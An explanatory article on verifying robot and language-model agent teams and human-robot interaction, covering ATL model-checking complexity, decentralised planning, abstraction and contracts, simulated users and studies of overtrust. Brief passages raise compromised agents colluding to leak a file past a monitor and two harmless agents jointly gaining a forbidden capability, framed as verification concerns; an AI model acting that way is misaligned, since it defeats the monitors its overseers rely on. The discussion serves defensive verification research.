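A richer logic, ATL*, lets engineers combine several statements about time in a single claim about a coalition, such as "these robots can ensure that, if the lift keeps coming back, every parcel gets delivered". Alur and colleagues showed that checking ATL* is *2EXPTIME-complete*, again when every agent sees everything. The time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a number with 309 digits for n = 10. If the formula stays below a fixed length, the time is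 polynomial in the size of the listed model. Many useful requirements are short, so this growth is less of a problem than it looks.

### When agents see different things

Real robots see only part of their surroundings and have to act on what their own sensors have reported. If agents with such partial views can remember everything they have observed (*perfect recall*) and act as a coalition, ATL model checking becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

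Alur and colleagues stated this result in 2002, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published the first full proof in 2011, in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof needs only three agents and the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok, which means that agents 1 and 2 can keep things "ok" for ever.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent that can't tell two histories apart must act the same way in both. Dima and Ţiplea arranged what agents 1 and 2 can see so that this constraint forces them to simulate, step by step, any program the designer chooses. The agents can keep "ok" true forever exactly when that program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts, so no algorithm can decide the ATL question either. This holds even though the model has a finite number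 of states, because the histories that the agents remember can grow without limit.

The result depends on both the coalition and the unlimited memory. For a single agent with a partial view, the problem is decidable, though EXPTIME-complete in the version that Alur and colleagues studied. It is also decidable for coalitions whose members react only to what they see now, according to *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023). *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) showed that giving agents a fixed amount of memory puts the problem in the same complexity class as giving them none. If the memory must be finite but can be any size, the problem is again undecidable for three or more players.

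If the agents' programs are given and have a fixed amount of memory, checking how they behave together is an ordinary model-checking problem, which is decidable but may be enormous. The undecidability theorem concerns whether any winning strategy exists. Dantas and colleagues describe the undecidable case as the realistic one for language-model agents. They are right that these agents can't observe one another's reasoning, but they make verification sound more hopeless than it is. The theorem matters more for security, where a tester wants to know whether two compromised agents could find any way to leak a file past a monitor.

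### Planning for robots that cannot talk freely

A tester also needs to know what a team could have achieved. If two robots drop a box, they may have planned badly, or the task may have been impossible with their sensors.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman studied problems in which several agents share one goal, each agent receives its own observations, and chance partly determines what happens. They modelled these problems as DEC-POMDPs (decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes) and asked whether the agents have a joint plan whose expected total reward over T steps is at least K.

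The number of possible plans grows extremely fast. Suppose each robot gets one of two sensor readings at every step and then chooses between two actions. Over three steps it can receive 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different sequences of readings, counting those of one, two and three steps, and a plan must specify an action for each. One robot therefore has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible plans. A pair has about 268 million combinations of plans, or about 10¹⁸ if a fourth step is added.

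A single robot with poor sensors also faces many histories, but it can summarise each one as a set of probabilities for where it is and what is around it. Two robots have no such shared summary, because each must also allow for what the other may have seen. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is *NEXP-complete* for two or more agents if T is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. For one agent with partial observation, the same problem is only PSPACE-complete.

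NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues thought they probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, but this is unproven.

Communication between agents can help a great deal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a channel that makes every observation public turns the decentralised problem back into a centralised one. However, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied. These findings are compatible if sending messages uses time or other resources, since the agents must then also plan when to communicate. Robots pushing a box, for example, may lose time whenever they stop to exchange messages.

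### What a worst-case result implies

These theorems show that no tool can quickly return a correct verdict for every multi-agent system. If a supplier advertises such a tool, the tool either accepts only some systems or sometimes gives no answer.

The hard cases in the proofs are artificial, like agents whose partial views force them to imitate a computer, so the proofs don't show that any particular warehouse is hard to check. Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of decentralised problems that are much easier than the general case, including some in which each agent's actions and observations are independent of the others'. Two of their algorithms find the best plan in polynomial time for useful classes of tasks with a definite goal. The five robots on the laptop were also far easier to check than a count of their joint poses would suggest.

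A checker that succeeds with five robots may not succeed with fifteen, or with the same five after someone changes the route planner. An engineer usually has to run the checker to find out.

### Making the problem smaller

*Abstraction* removes detail from the model. Without headings, a robot on the 20-by-20 floor has 400 states and five robots have about 10¹³, roughly a thousand times fewer than with headings. The simplified robot can set off in any direction without turning first, so it can do everything the detailed robot can. If the simplified robots never collide, the detailed ones never do either. However, the checker may raise false alarms by reporting a collision that needs an impossible sideways move. Other simplifications are worse because they hide real failures. In Trinh and colleagues' model, cells wider than about 28 cm could have let two robots collide between steps without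 the checker detecting it.

*Symmetry* helps if the robots are interchangeable. The checker then needs only one of the 5! = 120 ways of assigning five robots to five positions, but a factor of 120 is small compared with 10¹⁶. Symmetry also conflicts with good design. Identical robots are the ones that block doorways and arrive at crossings together, and the usual remedy, giving one of them priority, removes some of the symmetry that made them easier to check.

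*Assume-guarantee contracts* avoid building the joint model at all. The engineer checks each robot separately against a stand-in for the others, which may do anything that the contract allows. For two robots, the contract could be:

- Robot 1 assumes that robot 2 has moved at most one cell per step so far.
- Robot 1 guarantees that in the next step it moves at most one cell, and does not enter a cell that robot 2 could occupy after that step.

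Robot 2 has the same contract with the names exchanged. If both robots keep their contracts, they can't collide or swap places. To check robot 1, the computer combines each of its 1,600 states with each of the stand-in's 400 possible cells, which gives 640,000 combinations. If extra robots can only make a robot more cautious, five checks of this size replace a single check of 10¹⁶ states.

Each robot behaves well only if the other does, but this circularity is harmless here because neither robot has broken the contract at the start. If both have kept it so far, each keeps it for one more step, so neither ever breaks it.

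The same reasoning fails for liveness. Each polite robot at the doorway satisfies the contract "if the other robot eventually goes through, so will I". These contracts don't guarantee that either robot gets through, because two robots that wait forever also satisfy them. The step-by-step argument depends on finding the first moment when a robot violates its contract, and here there is no such moment. Both robots are guaranteed to get through only if one of them can do so without relying on the other.

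Alur and colleagues point out that ATL can express such unconditional guarantees. A robot that can reach its goal whatever the others do can still reach it when it becomes part of a larger system. But few robots in a crowded building can meet such a guarantee. Contracts with weaker promises are easier to satisfy, but someone has to write the assumptions and make sure that everything else on the floor meets them, including visitors who don't know about the contract.

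A *cutoff* is a number c such that, if a requirement holds for every group of up to c agents, it also holds for every larger group. For example, if it can be shown that any collision in a swarm of a thousand robots would still happen after removing all but four of them, then checking groups of up to four is enough. This argument works only if the removed robots made no difference to the others, so it needs simple, nearly identical robots that interact in limited ways. Whether a requirement holds for all group sizes is undecidable in general, meaning that no method can settle the question for every kind of swarm.

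Without such a proof, the behavior of small groups is a poor guide to that of large ones. For example, a robot that gets through the doorway alone fails when a second robot is also trying to get through. In the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents that shared a budget also became more passive as their teams grew.

*Statistical model checking* runs the model many times at random to estimate how often the requirement fails, instead of visiting every state. By a standard bound, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to estimate the probability of failure to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, whether the model has a thousand states or 10¹⁶.

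The result is an estimate, not a proof, and getting within one in ten thousand by the same formula takes about 184 million runs. Engineers must also specify how likely each event is, such as a late message. An ordinary model checker doesn't need these probabilities because it tries every order of events. But it shows only whether a collision is possible, so it doesn't distinguish a collision that happens once in a billion runs from one that happens every day.

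### What researchers have verified in teams of language models

Most of these methods assume that someone can write down an agent's rules. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Only two verify multi-agent systems, and both reduce the system to a single automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them.

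One study, on allocating tasks to several robots in manufacturing, checks a single automaton that combines them. The other, AgentVerify, places the language model inside a finite-state machine as a component that can return any permitted output, and then checks CTL formulas. Neither uses ATL or another method for reasoning about what a coalition of agents can force.

Combining agents into one automaton is reasonable, as in the two-robot check, and treating the language model as unpredictable is a cautious abstraction. But the combined automaton no longer represents which agent knows what, so the checker can't show whether two agents with different information could work together to defeat a safeguard. This matters for failures like Spera's counterexample, in which two agents that are harmless separately gain a forbidden capability together. Combining the agents also doesn't prevent state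 explosion.

The survey may have missed some work. One reviewer chose the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant records it had left out. Dantas and colleagues also mention two newer tools outside the main survey: a model checker for ATL* and a verified detector of timing conflicts between language-model agents.

Verification is hard to scale even for one agent. In one study, formal checks of a single agent's plans handled between 5 and 30 actions. Another tool checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if someone has laid out the whole workflow beforehand. Many agents decide what to do as they go, so there is no such workflow to check.

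Dantas and colleagues propose research on assume-guarantee contracts between agents. Someone would first have to state precisely what one agent may assume about another's messages, and language models cannot yet write such statements reliably. On one benchmark, models translated plain-language task descriptions into a formal planning language. About 96% of the translations had correct syntax, but only 25–34% had the right meaning.

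## Why are people so hard to include in a test?

To check whether two robots can collide, a model checker needs the rules each robot follows, but nobody can write down such rules for a person. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) concludes that verifying a complete human–robot system is unrealistic, because physical systems are uncertain, people have their own characteristics and behaviour, and people and machines affect each other.

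Engineers can still prove things about the robot, but only under stated assumptions about the person. For example, they may be able to prove that an arm never touches a worker whose hand moves slower than 2 m per second, but not that it never touches a worker at all. Kress-Gazit and colleagues see an advantage in having to write the assumption down, because it shows when the guarantee holds and helps designers plan for people violating the assumption. It is hard to find an assumption that real people satisfy and that is still strong enough to prove anything useful.

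### Variation, reaction, adaptation and danger

All robots of one type can share a model, but as Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out, there is no model of a typical person. A rehabilitation robot might give one patient just enough support to stay upright and give another so much that the exercise does no good. Crowds vary too, but benchmarks for crowd navigation simulate identical pedestrians who prefer the same speed and walk alone, according to *TAGA* (2025), although up to 70% of people in typical public spaces belong to a social group. A robot can therefore do well on such a benchmark without being tested on whether it goes around a group, such as a family, or cuts through it.

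People also react to the robot, including its appearance. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) sent a wheeled robot through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At first it carried a camera and a laptop, and diners in all but the thinnest crowds hardly noticed it. The researchers then built it out to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a head with a tablet for a face and a sun hat, which the diners liked. The results therefore apply to a robot that looked like this and had an operator within a few metres for emergency stops. The researchers acknowledge that the operator's presence probably biased the robot's performance.

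People adapt over weeks and months. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that operators become less cautious as they get used to a machine, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles, and that some may come to rely on a robot more than they should. A one-afternoon trial mostly measures people who are still being careful. People also change within a day, as they tire between morning and evening. The robot may be adapting too, and then each side's changes affect the other's. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that driving cultures may differ around the world because drivers have adapted to one another in this way.

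The fourth difficulty is that testers can't ask a volunteer to trip in front of a moving robot arm. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) describes testing in stages. First, a person in virtual reality reacts to a simulated robot, and sensors feed their movements back to the simulator. Next, the real robot works around a dummy, and only then around a real person. But the person in virtual reality knows the arm can't hurt them, and the dummy doesn't react, so neither of these early stages shows how a frightened worker would move.

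### Three ways to predict where a person will go

*Reachability analysis* computes everywhere a person could get to in a given time. On an open floor, someone with top speed v can be anywhere within v × t of their starting point after t seconds. The flying area in an experiment in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) was 3.66 m square. A person standing in the middle of a room that size can reach any corner within 2.6 seconds by walking at 1 m per second, or in less than 0.9 seconds by running at 3 m per second.

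A robot that stays out of the reachable area can't hit the person, whatever the person decides to do. This worst-case guarantee is the strongest available, and the separation distances used around industrial arms rest on similar reasoning. The guarantee fails if the person moves faster than the assumed limit, for example by lunging or falling, or if the sensors get the person's position wrong. Raising the limit makes such failures rarer but leaves the robot less space. In this room, a planner that looks three seconds ahead would find no safe place at all, even if the person only walks.

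The *noisily rational* model instead assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the action that best serves their goals. The probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available. Q(a) is the value of the action to the person. For someone walking to a door, a step has a higher value if it leaves a shorter route. The number β sets how strongly these values determine the choice. If there are two actions and their values differ by 1, the person takes the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

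A robot can apply the formula step by step to compute how likely the person is to be at each place at each future moment. Fisac and colleagues let their robot follow a plan only if the estimated chance of a collision was at most 1%. This probabilistic guarantee depends on both Q and β being right. At β = 5, the worse of the two actions has a probability of 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit, so the robot may fly straight through the place where that action would take the person. If the person steps there for a reason that Q leaves out, such as a puddle on the floor, the robot has left no safety margin.

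*Learned predictors* are trained on recorded movements and don't need anyone to write down the person's goals. One in Liu's slides infers from a worker's movements whether the worker is reaching for something or assembling. With ordinary training, its accuracy peaked at about 86%. It reached 92% after the researchers used a verification tool to find examples that the network misclassified, had a person check them, and added them to the training data.

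Verification tools can prove that small changes to an input don't change a network's answer. This is useful for photographs, but a small change in the path of a worker's hand may be what shows that the worker has started to do something else. In the same experiment, another training method added altered movements without a human check, and many of them got the wrong label. The method's accuracy eventually fell to 59%.

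A learned predictor therefore supports a claim about average accuracy for people and places like those in the recordings. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy can drop in a new location or traffic setting, and that recordings contain too few of the rare, dangerous moments that matter most for safety.

### The frozen robot problem

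Suppose a robot has to cross a busy lobby and predicts each person's path separately. Its uncertainty about each person grows the further ahead it looks, so each prediction widens into a region that the robot must avoid. With enough people, these regions block every way forward, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem.

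*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier research that even perfect prediction of each individual would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. For example, five people might walk side by side down a corridor towards a robot that knows exactly where each will go if nothing gets in the way. There is no gap between them, so the robot has no permitted path. In reality, the people would make a gap as the robot approached, as they would for another person. The predictions leave this out because they treat each person's path as independent of what the robot does.

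The planner that Trautman and colleagues tested in the cafeteria predicts everyone's path jointly, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate prediction for each agent, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two agents too close together. For two agents at distance d, it multiplies the probability by 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²), where h sets the size of the safety margin and α its strength. With α = 1, the factor is 0 if the agents are in the same spot and close to 1 if they are far apart. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path and repeats the calculation. In the most probable combinations, the people and the robot each give way a little.

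The researchers collected 488 runs over about three months. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed once the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control.

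This is good evidence that modelling cooperation helps, at least in one cafeteria, where the researchers had already recorded where people tended to linger. But the method makes the robot's safety depend partly on other people, and a diner looking at a phone may not step aside. Trautman and colleagues also concede that their approach assumes correct predictions, an assumption that is presumably false.

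Refusing to rely on anyone's cooperation can also stop a system from doing its task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a car joining a motorway. The safest choice is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road the car might never join.

### Confidence-aware prediction

Fisac and colleagues dealt with over-cautious prediction differently. They treated β in the noisily rational model as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person, whereas most researchers treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a robot that can't detect the spill. When the robot's model explains a person poorly, the robot should be less confident in its predictions.

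The robot considers about ten possible values of β and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the person moves. Suppose there were only two values, β = 0 and β = 5, which the robot considered equally likely, and the person had two actions whose values differed by 1. If the person takes the better action, the probability of β = 5 rises from 50% to 67%. If the person takes the worse one, it falls to 1.3%. One surprising step is enough to make the robot cautious, while its confidence builds more slowly. The method also gives less weight to older observations, so the robot can regain confidence once the person becomes predictable again.

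To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. They compared the adaptive robot with one whose confidence was always high (β = 10) and one whose confidence was always low (β = 0.05).

- When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three performed about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and also took longer to reach their destination.
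- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

The low-confidence robot should have been the most cautious, but surprisingly it wasn't the safest in the second case. Constant caution evidently doesn't guarantee more distance.

The safety guarantee combines a worst-case bound on how far the drone can stray from its planned path with a probability for where the person will be. The probabilistic part can understate the risk because, to save time, the drone estimates the risk of a whole flight from its single most dangerous moment. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning makes up for this.

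The method also solves only part of the frozen robot problem, because it removes unnecessary caution around people who behave predictably. In a crowd where many people keep changing course, the robot's confidence in its predictions would fall, and the regions it must avoid would expand again. The method also assumes a single person who does not react to the robot. The replayed walks fit that assumption by design, because recorded movements can't change in response to the robot.

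### Simulated pedestrians

A simulated person can react to the robot without being in danger. Wang and colleagues built a simulated pedestrian that crosses roads in CARLA, a driving simulator. It sees only the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, misjudges distances somewhat, updates its decision every 0.3 seconds and takes about another third of a second to start moving. It can stop, walk, run or step back. The researchers trained it by trial and error, with a reward of 40 points for getting across, a penalty of 120 for being hit, and small penalties for waiting and running.

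The simulated pedestrian hesitated more in heavy traffic, as people do, although nobody had programmed it to hesitate. It also accepted smaller gaps after a long wait and sometimes turned back halfway. In all, it reproduced ten patterns that researchers have found in real pedestrians, but for most of them only the direction of the effect matched. For example, more traffic led to more hesitation, but the amount did not necessarily match human data.

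Cars hit this pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. Both rates are far above those on real roads, perhaps partly because the researchers had stopped the cars from yielding to pedestrians during training. Such a pedestrian may help testers find situations that a self-driving car handles badly, but it can't be used to estimate how many people the car would hit in a real city.

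Testers also have to decide how much simulated people should make way for the robot. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the simulated people can't see the robot during training, so it has to learn to avoid them without their help. In the tests they can see it and make way, which the researchers consider more realistic. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the robot's results include some help from the pedestrians. Simulated people may also move differently from real ones, which *Ratatouille* (2025) warns can affect a robot's performance unpredictably.

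The choice of simulated population can even change which robot seems to perform best. In *PopNavShift* (2026), Tan, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model profiles of 600 fictional people and asked it how each person would respond to a robot in eight situations. They turned the answers into settings for simulated pedestrians, such as walking speed, preferred distance and willingness to yield. They compared three ways of steering a robot: avoiding people at the last moment, yielding early, and relying on both robot and pedestrian to adjust their paths.

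The researchers put the people in 202 of the profiles under a deadline and changed nothing else. This reversed 8.6% of the comparisons between steering methods on the robot's travel time, and 22.4% on the average delay to pedestrians. A robot that delays pedestrians less than another robot does on a quiet afternoon may therefore delay them more at rush hour. But Tan and colleagues did not use observed walks to fit their conversion of answers into movement, so these percentages show how sensitive such tests can be, not how real commuters behave.

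Changing one trait at a time may pose a further problem. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that when researchers change the conditions of an experiment, a language model may also change other characteristics of the person it is simulating. If researchers add a deadline, for instance, the model might simulate someone more aggressive as well as more hurried. The experiment would then compare two different groups of people.

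### Language models as users

Developers of customer-service agents also need people to test on, but they often use a language model to play the customer. To see how well this works, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people carry out 165 airline and shopping tasks with an AI agent, then repeated the tasks with 31 language models playing the customers (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026).

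The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers made the agent look better than it was. They gave all the necessary details at the start and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. About 29% of the messages from real people were very short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. Telling one model how real customers differ from simulated ones made some of its behaviour more realistic but reduced its overall similarity to people.

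The benchmark's scoring also often disagreed with real users. It checks automatically whether the agent left the database in the right state. Real users considered 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. A simulator that predicted the benchmark score perfectly would still not predict whether users were satisfied.

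Simulated customers also represent some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 points for the second. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates were 52% and 33%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would have missed the difference between the dialect groups.

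The simulations underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some moderate ones. Part of the error on the hardest tasks may be statistical, because the researchers rated each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, and a task can fail five times in a row by chance.

A simulator can also produce a behaviour at a plausible rate but at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies in existing chatbot conversations. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of replies after the chatbot had challenged their view and in 8.2% after it had agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of replies in both cases. Its reaction depended much more on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot agreed with one user's mistaken claim about black holes, the real user repeated the claim, while the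 simulated user corrected it.

This matters for tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Such a test needs a user who insists they are right when they are wrong, and this simulator mostly applied pressure when the chatbot was wrong. Other simulators did better. Two Claude models responded to disagreement about as real users did, though they pushed back at least twice as often after a challenge. Language models classified all the replies, so some of the classifications are probably wrong.

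The evidence is more favourable for surveys. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 to 0.94. *UXAgent* (2025) cites another in which language models simulated the survey answers of 1,052 people with a reported accuracy of 85%. But a single answer is much easier to imitate than a person's reactions to a robot or a chatbot over several minutes. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that even in that task, signs of bias and a lack of depth kept GPT-4o from accurately simulating the 30 human participants.

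Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. This is practical for customer service, where a bad conversation does little harm. For a self-driving car, the most important cases to repeat are near-collisions, where researchers can study people only through virtual reality or recordings of real incidents.

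## When do people trust robots too much or too little?

How people behave around a robot depends partly on how reliable they think it is. A worker who believes that a robot arm always stops in time may reach past it, and one who doubts this may switch the arm off. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define *trust* as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as following a robot down a corridor. *Trustworthiness* is how well the robot actually does the task.

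Whether people rely on a robot depends on more than how much they trust it. A nurse may trust a delivery robot but carry the medicine by hand because calling the robot takes longer, or may use a robot they distrust because the ward is busy.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. *Overtrust* exceeds what the system can do, and *undertrust* (Lee and See call it distrust) falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automated controllers and rejected them, although the controllers could have helped.

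Suppose a warehouse robot advises a worker on whether stacked loads are stable. The robot judges 95% of dry loads correctly but only 60% of wet ones, and the worker alone judges 80% of each kind correctly. Out of 100 loads, 10 are wet.

| What the worker does | Mistakes on 90 dry loads | Mistakes on 10 wet loads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Never follows the robot | 18 | 2 | 20 |
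| Follows it on dry loads only | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

Undertrust causes the most mistakes here, but overtrust doubles the mistakes on wet loads. Telling the worker that the robot is right 91.5% of the time would not help much, because the worker needs to know when to doubt it. Lee and See define *resolution* as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

### The evacuation experiment

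*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports the best-known experiment on overtrust, which Paul Robinette led at Georgia Tech. According to the university's article *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. The volunteers did not know what the study was about. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

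The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which had exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. In further exploratory tests, the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

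The sample was small but still informative. If only three quarters of people would follow a robot they had seen fail, 13 people in a row would do so about 2% of the time. A bigger limitation is that most of the volunteers were college students at one university, so the result may not hold for other people or places.

The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure. Volunteers may also have trusted the university not to put them in danger, or suspected a drill. If people are trusting the institution behind the robot, making the robot's faults more obvious won't help much. Following the robot also may not have been a mistake, because the familiar way out led through smoke.

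However, more realism seems to have increased trust. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers called their result "preliminary evidence", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016).

Later evacuation studies have had mixed results. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in a study with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit (*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*). This supports the finding that people follow evacuation robots, but does not show how many would follow one that had just failed.

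Alan Wagner worked on both studies. In his 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, he found only one human evacuation experiment with a physical robot from outside the same research group. About 12% of evacuees followed the robot in that experiment. The 12% and 100% results are too far apart for either to represent evacuations in general.

Trusting a robot too little would also be dangerous in a fire. Wagner notes that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began.

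*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment that addresses some of the objections. Participants first explore a building freely, and the robot tells them they may use any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins. It then advises hiding, and later leads the participant towards the shooter and away from nearby exits. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice.

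### Advice from a robot that guesses

People also defer to robots when they have time to think. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments using a drone-warfare game, with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

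When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. The robot's physical presence made no difference in the first experiment, and a more humanlike robot had only slightly more influence in the second.

Participants were not necessarily irrational to change their answers. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 90% of the time should switch when they disagree, because if that belief is correct, the robot would be right in 78% of disagreements. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. They rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

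They also had little chance to find out that the robot was guessing, since nobody told them which answers were correct. It disagreed with them in about six of the 12 rounds, and few people would notice the difference between that and the roughly four disagreements they would have had with a robot that was right 90% of the time.

People seem to be more critical of a robot's advice when they can check it against something else. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, participants rated their trust in a robot's threat assessments at about 4 out of 5 when the assessment matched the visible danger, and about 2.5 when it did not. But doubt doesn't always stop people from following a robot. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered, and many participants were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference.

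### What makes people trust a robot?

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of earlier studies, using two measures. The correlation *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, shows how closely trust varies with some factor. Cohen's *d*, used for experiments, is the difference between two groups' average trust, in standard deviations.

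| Factor | Correlation r (studies) | Experimental effect d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes, such as its personality or humanlike form | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Team, task and surroundings | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

If trust scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means that about 76% of people in one group trust the robot more than the average person in the other group. Performance has a fairly large effect, though the estimate comes from only two experiments. A correlation of 0.34 also leaves about 88% of the variation in trust unexplained.

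The figure for the person is even less certain. It combines one study that found almost no effect with another that found a large negative one, so it is not evidence that personality or training is unimportant. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update of the analysis, found significant human factors. According to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot factors still had more influence, but people's satisfaction with the interaction also mattered.

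*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) grouped studies from 2011 to 2020 by what people were risking. Trust was most likely to rise in studies where people depended on a robot's performance without knowing how competent it was. But the model comparing the groups was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that performance matters more than the other factors.

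These analyses mostly show what raises or lowers trust, not what makes it match a robot's reliability. A friendly voice that increases trust in a reliable robot may do the same for an unreliable one. Low trust can also be correct. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a military robot that American forces deployed in Iraq in 2007 but never used in the field because soldiers did not trust it. Their distrust may have been justified, since malfunctions had caused the robot to move unexpectedly.

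### Why measures of trust disagree

Most of the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust once, with a questionnaire after the interaction. This is easy to do, but a single score can't show whether trust collapsed after an error and then recovered. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people could move a trust slider whenever they liked while a robot attempted to grasp objects. The slider can record changes as they happen, but when someone doesn't move it, their trust may be steady or they may have forgotten to update it.

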